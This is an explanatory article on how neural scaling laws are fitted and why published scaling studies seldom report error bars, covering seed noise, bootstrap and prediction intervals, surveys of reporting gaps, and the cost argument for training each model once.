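# Why published scaling-law studies rarely report uncertainty

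## How a scaling law is fitted and what an error bar on it would mean

In machine learning, a scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the equation to a set of affordable training runs, then use it to predict the result of a run too expensive to try first. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, traces the modern study of these relations to 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues found in several fields that test error falls as a power of the amount of training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar trends for language models, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used over 400 trained models to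 work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. They tested the answer by training a model named Chinchilla, and their equation is now known by that name.

Researchers often publish scaling laws without an uncertainty range for the fitted constants or the forecast. How much that matters depends on what the range would describe, which depends on how researchers fit the law.

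### From training runs to a curve

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the work into four stages: design, training, evaluation and fitting.

To design a scaling study, researchers choose model sizes and data budgets. A model's size, N, is its number of parameters (adjustable numbers), and its data budget, D, is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Few studies are that large. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that, among those reporting the number of data points per fitted law, the number ranged from 4 to several hundred and was mostly below 50.

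Each training run starts from a seed, a number that initializes the computer's random number generator and so determines the model's initial parameters and, usually, the order of the training data. A replicate run repeats the same training with a different seed and ends at a slightly different loss. The spread in final loss between replicates is the seed noise.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2, in natural-log units, corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent.

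With a table of sizes, data budgets and losses in hand, the researcher fits a curve. The form that Hoffmann and colleagues made standard is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted final loss. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Fitting the law means searching for the values of the five constants that bring the curve closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and measured loss using the Huber loss, which limits the influence of a few odd runs. They ran the search from a grid of starting points because a single search can get stuck at a poor fit.

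Training compute is C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting operations. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, for a total of roughly six per parameter per token.

With C fixed, a larger model has to see less data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss equation and looking for the N with the lowest loss gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. From it follows that the best model size grows as C^a, where

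a = β/(α + β)

and the best data budget grows as C^(1−a). If a is one half, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times the data, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods put a between 0.46 and 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues had put it at 0.73, which turns the same hundredfold increase into a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times the data. An error of a few tenths in this one exponent would change what a laboratory builds.

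### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

If each run uses the best split of its compute, C, the loss above the floor, or excess loss, follows a power law, k/C^γ, with k and γ constant. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope −γ, log(excess loss) = log k − γ log C, so every tenfold increase in compute divides the excess loss by the same factor. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that the line is straight only over a middle range, between an early plateau where the model has learned little and the floor.

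Here is a small invented data set, with five runs spaced a factor of ten apart.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Final loss | Excess over an assumed floor of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.58 | 1.78 |
| 10^19 | 3.10 | 1.30 |
| 10^20 | 2.69 | 0.89 |
| 10^21 | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| 10^22 | 2.25 | 0.45 |

An ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of the first and last columns gives an exponent γ of 0.150. The line predicts a loss of 2.03 at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest run.

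On a plot, these five points would appear to lie almost exactly on the fitted line. The vertical axis has to cover a fourfold fall in excess loss, while the scatter is only about 2 percent. If the points filled a graph ten centimetres tall, the typical miss would be a little over one millimetre, about the width of the dot. But the line is shallow, so a small vertical miss corresponds to a much larger horizontal one. With this exponent, halving the excess loss takes about a hundred times the compute, and a 2 percent change in excess loss corresponds to a change of about 13 percent in compute. The scatter therefore matters most when a reader uses the graph to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss.

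### Four different error bars

Someone asked to put an error bar on this law could be describing any of four things.

One source of uncertainty is seed noise. Suppose the researcher trained the 10^20 model twice more with new seeds, and the losses were 2.70 and 2.72 beside the original 2.69. The standard deviation, about 0.015, measures how much the loss in that one row of the table varies with the seed. The scatter of the five points around the line hints at the size of this noise, but with one run per row, nobody can tell it from a real bend in the curve.

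A parameter interval is a range of plausible values for a fitted constant. For the exponent here, the textbook 95 percent interval runs from 0.142 to 0.158. It is wide relative to the scatter because fitting two constants to only five points leaves little information for estimating the noise. More runs would narrow it, even if each run were just as noisy.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the result of a future run at a stated scale. For a straight-line fit, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the standard formula:

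ŷ ± t × √( MSE × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) )

Here ŷ is the forecast, n is the number of runs and MSE is the estimated variance of the scatter. The multiplier t depends on n and is 3.18 for five runs. The last term grows with the distance between the new run, at x, and the centre of the old ones, at x̄. The 1 accounts for random variation in the new run itself. At 10^24 FLOP the interval runs from 2.01 to 2.05, or about 10 percent of the excess loss either way, compared with 6 or 7 percent for a new run at 10^20. Measured along the compute axis, the interval at 10^24 extends by nearly a factor of two in each direction. Random variation in the new run accounts for most of the variance in the middle of the data but only about a third of it at 10^24, where the rest comes from uncertainty about the line.

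The largest of the five runs has the most influence on that forecast and is also the most expensive to repeat. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights for evenly spaced runs. With those weights, a 1 percent error in the largest run's excess loss moves the forecast in this example by 1 percent, while the same error in the middle run moves it by 0.2 percent.

The equation itself may also be wrong. The intervals above all assume a floor of 1.80. If the floor is set at 1.70 instead, the refitted curve still passes within 0.025 of every point, as the original did, but the exponent becomes 0.134 and the forecast 2.00, both outside those intervals. The intervals were calculated correctly, but they leave out uncertainty about the floor. Some wrong equations can be detected because they fit poorly. Dropping the floor altogether, as in the simple power laws of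 Kaplan and colleagues, gives a forecast of 1.74, but that curve misses the middle point by 0.085 and its errors follow a visibly curved pattern.

If the floor were fitted along with the other constants, the parameter interval would include this uncertainty and be wider. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it because the estimated floors varied greatly. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched four published sets of runs for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. The extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss. Unlike a 95 percent interval, the range between these curves has no stated probability, and part of it reflects imperfect optimisation in the standard procedure.

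Even a wide interval of this kind covers only curves of the assumed family, so it does not account for the possibility that the true trend bends beyond the largest run. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed some curvature in their results at high compute, left it out of the fitted law, and wrote that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

An error bar needs a label that states which sources of uncertainty it covers. *M3* (2026), which describes a model of financial-market data, labels its interval well. It fits its scaling law to 20 runs, one per setting, and reports a 95 percent interval for α of 0.26 to 0.51. The accompanying text states that the interval applies only to the chosen grid of runs and the assumed equation, and that it excludes run-to-run randomness because no setting had a second run. The intervals in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*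 (2026) instead show how much a law's average prediction error depends on which larger runs happened to be in the test set. They explicitly exclude both seed noise and uncertainty in the fit.

### The bootstrap

The textbook formulas suit a straight line. For the five-constant equation, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which refits the equation to many random resamples of the data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had 240 data points reconstructed from a published graph. They drew 240 points at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some runs appeared two or three times and others not at all. They fitted the law to this resampled set, recorded the constants, and repeated the process 4,000 times. The spread of the 4,000 results shows how much the constants depend on which runs were in the sample. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026)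 has 95 percent intervals built the same way from 1,500 resamples.

The bootstrap requires no new training, only refitting the curve to losses the researcher already has. With five runs the method is crude, since a typical resample leaves out one or two of them, but with dozens it becomes practical. It can still go wrong, as when a fault in the fitting software made one set of the original Chinchilla intervals far too narrow. The bootstrap also cannot show that the equation is wrong, because every refit uses the same one.

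A bootstrap range for the constants leaves out the random variation in the next run, so it is not a prediction interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) uses 200 resamples to put ranges on its law's test error. For the uncertainty of a predicted loss, it uses a separate technique, conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the law's errors on runs outside the fit.

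### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether leaving out such intervals is a reasonable way to save money or a fault. The argument for leaving them out starts with the expense of training, which Hoffmann and colleagues gave as the reason they had only two comparable runs at large scale. Repeating a run also uses money that could pay for a larger one, which would test the law directly, as Chinchilla did. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues against leaving them out because people use scaling laws to decide whether to commit more compute, and a simple point estimate is "too risky" for that decision.

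Cost is a strong reason not to measure seed noise, because doing so requires new training runs. It is a much weaker reason to omit a parameter interval, which needs no new runs. Resampling can't settle whether the equation is right, though a larger run might. The reasons for omitting an error bar therefore depend largely on which kind is missing.

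## What scaling-law papers report and leave out

Li and colleagues checked which details a reader could find in each of the 51 scaling papers they surveyed.

| Detail given | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with fitted numbers | 45 |
| How the researchers trained the models | 40 |
| What the variables in the equation mean | 36 |
| How the researchers evaluated the models | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
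| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| Scores for the trained models, or the models themselves | 17 |

The last row comes closest to run-level data, which means a table listing the size, training data, compute and final loss of every run. Anyone with such a table can refit the law, bootstrap it or try another equation. Besiroglu and colleagues had no such table for Chinchilla, so they had to read its runs off a graph. In the survey's paper-by-paper entries, 14 papers released scores and three released only checkpoints, which are saved copies of the models. About 30 released no scores, checkpoints or analysis code.

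Li and colleagues did not count the papers that report a confidence interval. The closest thing they recorded is whether a paper validated its law at all. They write that a majority did not, but the majority is slim. Their entries mark 25 of the 51 papers as validated, 10 as not validated and 11 as not specifying, and treat the question as inapplicable to the other five. Validation could mean a confidence interval, a measure of how closely the curve follows the points, or held-out extrapolation, which tests the law on runs larger than any used to fit it. Most of the validated papers relied on extrapolation. The survey names four papers that used intervals and measures of fit, but it omits Hoffmann and colleagues, who printed ranges for their exponents.

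Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, found similar gaps in code sharing. Of the 45 papers they checked, 22 linked to a code repository, 29 did not share training code and 27 (60 percent) did not share analysis code. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 63 percent did not share analysis code. About half of the 45 papers appear in both surveys, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent samples would give.

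### Eight influential papers

The table below compares eight influential papers, including those of Kaplan and Hoffmann. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covers translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. A 2020 paper by Tom Henighan and colleagues fits laws to images and video as well as text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2021) and *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) cover translation. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) covers models that send each token through only some of their parts, called experts. A 2024 paper by Tomer Porian and colleagues investigates why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results differ.

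The run counts, the last column, and all the entries for Henighan and Porian come from Li and colleagues. A dash means their survey did not record replicate runs.

| Paper | Runs per fitted law | Replicate runs | Uncertainty in the fitted law | Scores released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | 9 | Several seeds in some translation tests | Fit error for translation curves | No |
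| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 40–150 | Seed noise estimated, number of seeds not given | No interval on exponents | No |
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 | 6–10 | – | Not specified, per the survey | No |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021 | 12–14 | Four seeds for each of eight models | Intervals and fit measures, per the survey | No, analysis code only |
| Clark and colleagues, 2022 | 56 | Three seeds at one model size | Not specified, per the survey | Yes |
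| Bansal and colleagues, 2022 | 10 | Yes, for two architectures | Simulated standard deviation of the exponent | No |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 200–450 | None described for the fits | 10th to 90th percentile of exponents | No |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | 16 | – | Confidence intervals | Yes |

Li and colleagues also cover Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. They count 150 data points used to fit its scaling laws but don't give the number of runs, and they list no released scores or analysis code.

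The number of data points can make a study look better supported than it is, because one training run can supply many points. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained up to 1,500 points for one of their fits by reading losses along the training curves. Points from the same run share a seed and much of their training history, so they are not independent. A bootstrap that treats them as independent will give an interval that is too narrow.

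Hestness and colleagues ran some replicates even though their experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In their first translation tests, they trained with several seeds and used the median result, which makes each point steadier but doesn't show how much the runs differed. Elsewhere they sometimes reran training with new seeds, but to find a better model, not to measure noise. They fitted exponents of −0.360 and −0.300 to two translation models of fixed size, with a typical error of less than 0.6 percent. That small error shows that the curves pass close to the points, but it doesn't give an uncertainty interval for the fitted parameters.

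### Kaplan and colleagues

Kaplan and colleagues report their main exponents to three decimal places, without an uncertainty interval for any of them. Loss falls as the 0.076 power of model size, the 0.095 power of data and the 0.050 power of compute. They do not describe averaging over random seeds for the data points used to fit these laws.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates seed noise in order to work out how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, meaning that its loss is within random variation of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. The paper says the loss varies by "roughly 0.02" between seeds, but not how many models were retrained or whether 0.02 is a standard deviation or a full range. An appendix reports a larger variation, about 0.05 from run to run, in tests of different learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters. It advises averaging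 several runs before believing any smaller improvement.

Under the paper's compute law, a difference of 0.02 at a loss of 2.5 corresponds to a difference of about 17 percent in compute, and a difference of 0.05 corresponds to about 50 percent. Noise of this size matters a great deal when comparing two runs, but much less when fitting an exponent to many runs over a wide range. For example, ten runs spread evenly over the paper's roughly thousandfold range of data sizes, each with seed noise of 0.02 at a loss near 3, would determine the data exponent to within about ±0.002.

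Other errors seem to have been larger. The data law has the form

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α_D

where D_c is a fitted constant and α_D is the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted these two constants once on their own and once as part of a larger equation that includes model size:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports two fits of how loss depends on dataset size. The exponent is 0.095 when dataset size is fitted alone and 0.103 when it is fitted jointly with model size, while the constant D_c falls from 54 trillion tokens to 18 trillion. The paper describes these differences as very slight, but for a large model trained on 22 billion tokens, the two sets of constants give losses of 2.10 and 2.00, a gap five times the paper's estimate of seed noise. The two fits used different sets of runs, which may account for part of the gap. An interval that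 covered only seed noise would have been too narrow to include both exponents.

Kaplan and colleagues' fits for compute and model size exclude single-layer models, and the fit for model size also excludes the largest models that had not finished converging. They report that including these runs changes the constants only marginally, but they do not give the alternative values.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" does give a range in one place. Its compute law and data law cannot both hold forever, because its recommended way of training adds data so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper puts the crossing point at about 10^24 FLOP and calls the numbers "highly uncertain", since they could be off by a factor of ten in either direction depending on the exact exponents. The warning was justified, because the rounded constants printed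 in the paper put the crossing at about 10^25 FLOP.

*The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, criticizes the early deep-learning studies for lacking statistical tests and rival equations, and concludes that a power law is no more than a "good candidate" for the true curve. Kaplan and colleagues did compare their power law with a logarithmic curve, but only by how well each appeared to fit.

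Li and colleagues later tried to fit the larger Kaplan equation to other sets of runs. Whatever they changed in the procedure, the best choice under the fitted law was to train on a single data point. They suspected that missing detail in the original paper was partly to blame. An error in the equation could also explain the result, because their survey prints both fractions upside down, as N/N_c and D/D_c. In that form, any fit in which loss falls with both model size and data makes it best to use almost no data or almost no parameters. If their code used the printed form, the failed fit is poor evidence about what the original paper left out.

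### How large seed noise is

Clark and colleagues trained too many models to repeat each one, so they retrained only a 130-million-parameter model, using three seeds for each of three routing methods, with 8 and with 256 experts. The losses differed by no more than 0.01 across seeds. They called this a close match to the 0.02 reported by Kaplan and colleagues.

Some later measurements are much smaller. Ghorbani and colleagues retrained eight translation models with four seeds each, and on most of their test sets the standard deviation averaged about 0.003. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model gave a standard deviation of 0.0027. In the same study, the estimated error from measuring loss on a finite sample of text shrinks as models grow and train for longer. Bansal and colleagues, however, found that the loss of translation models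 varied by up to 2 percent, or 0.04 at a loss of 2.

These figures are not directly comparable, because some are standard deviations, others are maximum differences, and the models performed different tasks. Even so, a tenfold spread means researchers cannot safely use a noise estimate from another paper.

Bansal and colleagues also estimated how their noise affected the exponent. They replaced the measured losses with random values that had a standard deviation of 2 percent, refitted the law, and repeated this many times. The resulting exponents had a standard deviation of 0.02, so the exponents of two architectures would have to differ by more than about 0.055 to pass the usual 95 percent test. The simulation needed no training beyond the few replicates that supplied the 2 percent figure. The result is probably cautious, because 2 percent was the top of the observed range.

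Repeating an experiment can also help a researcher judge whether a scaling law's error comes from a poor equation or from measurement noise. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) fits a law to image classifiers with some of their connections removed. The law's error on one set of networks had a standard deviation of 5.8 percent. Results varied enough across three seeds that measurement noise could account for much of that error.

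### Intervals without replicates

The financial-market model *M3* showed that a parameter interval does not require replicates. Li and colleagues credit Porian and colleagues with confidence intervals based on only 16 runs, and they say the same of a 2022 paper by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who also released their code, checkpoints and scores.

Hoffmann and colleagues drew 100 samples, each containing 80 percent of their data, and refitted the law to each one. Their first method gave a range of 0.488 to 0.502 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. This range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it is narrower than a 95 percent interval from the same samples would be. Besiroglu and colleagues later disputed the paper's intervals.

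Some papers qualify a fitted constant in words. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.0157 for compute and notes that its runs span only about 2.6 orders of magnitude. It adds that its separate exponents for model size and data may not extrapolate to the scale of large language models. If the compute law has no floor, an exponent of 0.0157 means that loss falls by only about 9 percent across the whole range, so the exponent is fitted to a small change in loss. The caveat warns readers to be careful with the exponent, but a numerical range would show how uncertain it is.

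### Machine learning before scaling laws

Machine-learning papers often omitted confidence intervals before most scaling-law papers appeared. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed 121 papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most prominent, that proposed a new method for learning from labelled examples. Of these, 32 percent gave confidence intervals for performance, but none of those explained how they calculated the intervals or cited a source for the method. Only 3 percent of the 121 made a formal statistical comparison with a competing method.

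These numbers are old and come from a single conference. They also concern a method's measured performance, which is easier to put an interval on than a fitted exponent. But Hestness and colleagues released their paper in December 2017, when most papers in the field had no intervals. Király and colleagues also reviewed only methods for tabular data, which generally take much less compute to rerun than a language model. The compute needed for reruns is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gaps they found.

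### Whether cost explains the gaps

Limited compute is a good explanation for the lack of replicates at the largest scales, where a second run takes as much compute as the first. It is less convincing for small models. In the five-run example from the previous section, training each of the four smaller models two more times would add only 20 percent to the total compute. The five replicates in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* used about 9 × 10^18 FLOP in total, roughly 1/64,000 of the compute used to train Gopher, the larger model that Hoffmann and colleagues compared with Chinchilla. Most researchers in this field also train small models. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that most used only models with fewer than a billion parameters, while 13 used models with more than 2 billion.

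Of the 51 papers, 23 did not describe how they fitted the curve, and 34 released neither scores nor checkpoints. Training costs cannot explain these omissions. Describing a fit takes a few sentences, and the researchers had already paid for the runs. Most of the papers that stated how many data points they used had fewer than 50, which would fit in a table on one page.

Commercial secrecy could explain some of the missing results. Sengupta and colleagues blame poor reproducibility on proprietary datasets and undisclosed training settings, and add that large experiments at industry laboratories often depend on private infrastructure. But overlapping teams can disclose different amounts. Nineteen of the Chinchilla paper's 22 authors had also signed the paper by Clark and colleagues a month earlier, yet Li and colleagues list analysis code and scores for the earlier paper and neither for Chinchilla.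 The Chinchilla runs may have been more valuable to competitors because they showed how to divide a training budget, but this is a guess.

Convention is a more plausible explanation for missing intervals than secrecy. Researchers tend to report what earlier papers reported and what reviewers ask for, and the 2017 figures suggest that reviewers often accepted papers without intervals. Secrecy is a poor explanation because once a company has published an exponent, adding the interval gives competitors very little more help. Hoffmann and colleagues printed ranges for their exponents even though they did not release their run-level data.

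Training costs are almost certainly not the whole explanation, because some of the missing items require no training. The case for convention and secrecy is weaker, since it rests mainly on ruling out training costs. Neither survey asked researchers why they left things out. Page limits, lack of time or little education in statistics could produce the same gaps, and releasing data can require legal approval and cleanup even when it requires no computing.

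A better test would be to compare how often cheap and expensive studies run replicates. Replicates should be common in papers that train only small models if cost is the main reason for single runs, but rare even there if the main reason is habit. This comparison can't be made from the published survey tables, because neither survey recorded which papers ran replicates.

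## The case for training each model once

Some researchers explain in print why they trained each model only once. The NeurIPS conference now has authors state on a checklist whether they report error bars "or other appropriate information" about statistical significance. They answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification.

### What authors write

Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) answered no in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*. They developed a way to train a language model on many computers that each exchange updates with only one or two others at a time, and compared its final loss with that of rival methods. To explain their answer, they cited "common practice in LLM pre-training" and said that repeating full runs with new seeds is often "prohibitively expensive". To compensate in part, they checked whether the same trends held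 for different numbers of computers, network layouts and model sizes.

In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained about 670 mixture-of-experts models, using up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP for each. They call it "infeasible" to train every configuration with several seeds, and they offer other statistics instead. To save compute, they compared configurations at a single middle width rather than finding the best width for each. They checked this shortcut with 144 small runs, in which the loss at the middle width had a correlation of 0.98 with the lowest loss at any width. They also report a "near-optimal band", the range of designs whose loss is within 0.1 percent of the best.

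The correlation supports the shortcut, and the band shows how much freedom a designer has, but neither measures how much the loss would change with a new seed. At a loss of 2.5, 0.1 percent is 0.0025, about the size of the seed noise in some other studies. Seed noise could therefore move a single design into or out of the band, although fitting a curve through many designs would average out some of it.

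Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, also answered yes. They explain the shape of scaling laws by tracking when a model learns each token, using more than 110 runs and 1,178 GPU-days. To justify their answer, they said they repeated the analysis on multiple runs and along different axes, such as model size and data, but they cited no interval or test.

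A third paper to answer "yes", *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026), is more precise about what its answer covers. The researchers trained about 1,900 small models to compare two ways of choosing the runs for a scaling study, and one way predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. The checklist answer says that these comparisons "measure fitting variability only". The researchers restarted the curve-fitting software with 30 different seeds but trained only one model at each combination of size and data. The 1,500 comparisons are therefore 50 comparisons refitted 30 times each, and the interval around 97.3 percent would be too narrow if a new set of training runs gave noticeably different losses. The researchers also repeated the experiment on one set of texts using lower-precision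 arithmetic, and the same method won 98.7 percent of the time.

Researchers also cite cost as a reason not to repeat experiments that involve no training. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, studied how accuracy improves when an existing model writes many answers to a question and then picks a winner in a knockout tournament. They ran each experiment once because of "high computational or monetary costs". But a tournament among 64 answers contains 32 separate two-answer contests and 16 separate four-answer tournaments, so they could average over several trials at every scale except the largest without running more experiments. The largest scale takes the most compute, and it is usually the one without a repeat in training studies too.

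The argument behind these answers has three premises:

1. Repeating runs multiplies the budget.
2. Seed noise in the loss is small.
3. A run at a new scale teaches more than a repeat, because a curve fitted to many runs averages out the noise in each.

Wan and colleagues come close to stating the last premise when they write that a law's reliability "hinges on the ratio of data points to fitted coefficients". Their example is Chinchilla, which fitted five constants to over 400 runs. If all three premises hold, a laboratory that repeats its runs is using compute to measure variation it could safely ignore, and would learn more by training a larger model.

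### What repeats cost

Suppose a study trains four models that use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, or 1,111 units in total. Training each model three times would add 2,222 units, or 200 percent. Authors seem to have this plan in mind when they call repeats infeasible.

Training only the two smallest models five times each would add 44 units, or about 4 percent, to the original budget. The largest run takes 90 percent of that budget, so almost any plan that doesn't repeat it is feasible.

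Published studies could also have repeated some of their runs with little extra compute. The 144 small runs that Wan and colleagues used to check their shortcut took 10^18 FLOP each, and repeating them all would have taken less than half the compute of one run at their largest scale. "Infeasible" fairly describes repeating all 670 runs, but not repeating the small ones. Kricheli and colleagues spent about 3,624 GPU-hours on training, or less than two GPU-hours per model. Repeating a hundred runs of average length would have added about 5 percent to that total.

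Five runs at each of two sizes are enough for a rough estimate of the noise. If the noise is the same at both sizes and follows a bell curve, the true standard deviation will usually be between 0.7 and 1.9 times the estimate. Three runs at one size are much less useful, because the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

Using small runs to estimate the noise in large ones assumes that the two are related. Some evidence supports this, but only at fairly small scales. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* found that the spread between seeds was up to three times larger with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) or a smaller batch (the amount of text used for each adjustment). It also found that larger models do best with lower learning rates, and that more training data calls for larger batches. If that pattern continues, well-tuned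 large runs should be less noisy than small ones, and an estimate from small runs would overstate the noise in large ones.

Large runs could also fail in ways that small ones rarely do. *PolyPythias*, a 2025 paper by Oskar van der Wal and colleagues, covers fifty training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. A handful of repeats is a poor way to find such outliers, because if one run in 25 went wrong, five repeats would include a bad one less than a fifth of the time. A researcher with a single large run can't tell directly whether the seed was unlucky, but would probably notice a severe failure in the training curve.

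### How small the noise is

The table gives four measurements of the spread in final loss. The third comes from a 2025 paper by Konwoo Kim and colleagues on training with limited data and unlimited compute.

| Study | What the researchers repeated | Spread in final loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* | Eight translation models with about 190 million to 1.6 billion parameters, four seeds each | Standard deviation of 0.0030 on the main test set, 0.0021 to 0.0057 across all test sets |
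| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | One language model with 50 million parameters, five seeds | Standard deviation of 0.0027 at the best settings |
| Kim and colleagues | Language models with 300 million parameters | 0.008 |
| *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* | Two translation models, five new samples of training data at each of three sizes | Standard deviation of up to 2 percent of the loss |

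The first two rows support the premise that noise is small. In the five-run example from the first section, a loss error of 0.003 in the 10^21 FLOP run is equivalent to a compute error of about 3 percent. A loss error of 0.008 is equivalent to a compute error of 8 or 9 percent, and a loss error of 2 percent is equivalent to a compute error of about 60 percent.

Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between the two translation studies. In the first, Ghorbani and colleagues kept the training data fixed at 2.2 billion sentence pairs and changed only the seed. They also took the median loss over the last 50,000 of 500,000 training steps, which smooths out fluctuations at the end of a run. Loss measured at a single final checkpoint might be noisier.

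Bansal and colleagues, who wrote the second paper, drew a new training set of at most a million sentence pairs for each repeat. Their figure therefore includes variation from which sentences the model saw, which matters most in small sets. They chose these sizes because the runs needed little compute, and they expected larger training sets to give less variation. Their 2 percent is best read as an upper limit for small data sets, not as a typical value for large language models.

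The OpenEuroLLM figure comes from only five runs. If the losses follow a bell curve, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.0016 to 0.0078. The upper end is close to Kim and colleagues' 0.008, so the two studies may not disagree. Very little of the OpenEuroLLM spread comes from the test itself. The researchers measured loss on 204,800 text sequences, and the error from using a finite sample was 0.0006.

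Wang and colleagues offer a possible reason for the low noise. They trained the same model three times with different seeds and tracked the loss on individual tokens. For the tokens they show, the loss stayed high for a while and then dropped sharply at a similar point in all three runs. If the order in which a model learns things depends mostly on the text and not on the seed, the average loss over many tokens should barely change between runs. But they present these tokens as representative and don't count how many behave this way.

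Defenders of single runs can also point out that other errors are often larger than seed noise. The OpenEuroLLM researchers fitted the Chinchilla equation to their smaller models and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The typical error was 0.0174, more than six times the seed noise they had measured. A different equation reduced the error to 0.0056, a larger improvement than eliminating seed noise could have produced.

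Bansal and colleagues found something similar when they tuned dropout, a setting that guards against overfitting, separately for each amount of data. The scaling exponent for English–German translation fell from 0.27 to 0.23, a larger change than seed noise would usually cause. A laboratory with money for extra runs might do better to spend it on tuning than on repeating runs with different seeds.

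### Whether a new size teaches more than a repeat

The third premise can be tested on the same ladder of four models. Suppose the researcher wants to forecast a run that uses 100,000 units of compute, a hundred times as much as the largest of the four. The next table applies the prediction-interval formula from the first section to several ways of using extra compute. It assumes that the points follow a straight line on logarithmic axes and the noise is the same at every size. The last two columns are in multiples of the seed noise.

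| Plan | Extra compute | Typical forecast error | Half-width of 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at each of the four sizes | None | 1.92 | 8.3 |
| Three runs at every size | 200% | 1.38 | 3.1 |
| Five runs at each of the two cheapest sizes | 4% | 1.70 | 3.8 |
| Ten different sizes costing 1 to 10 units, one run each | 3% | 1.79 | 4.0 |
| A fifth size costing 10,000 units | 900% | 1.45 | 4.6 |

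Repeating the two runs that use the least compute reduces the forecast's typical error only slightly, from 1.92 to 1.70, but cuts the width of the interval by more than half. Most of the narrowing comes from the multiplier t in the formula, which falls from 4.3 with four runs to 2.2 with twelve.

Adding a larger model improves the forecast more than the low-compute repeats do, but it takes over 200 times as much compute and leaves the researcher less sure how accurate the forecast is. It also tests whether the line stays straight beyond the previous largest run, a benefit the table can't show. If the trend bends there, all the other plans would give a narrow interval around the wrong answer. This is a good reason for a laboratory that was going to train larger models anyway to put them first.

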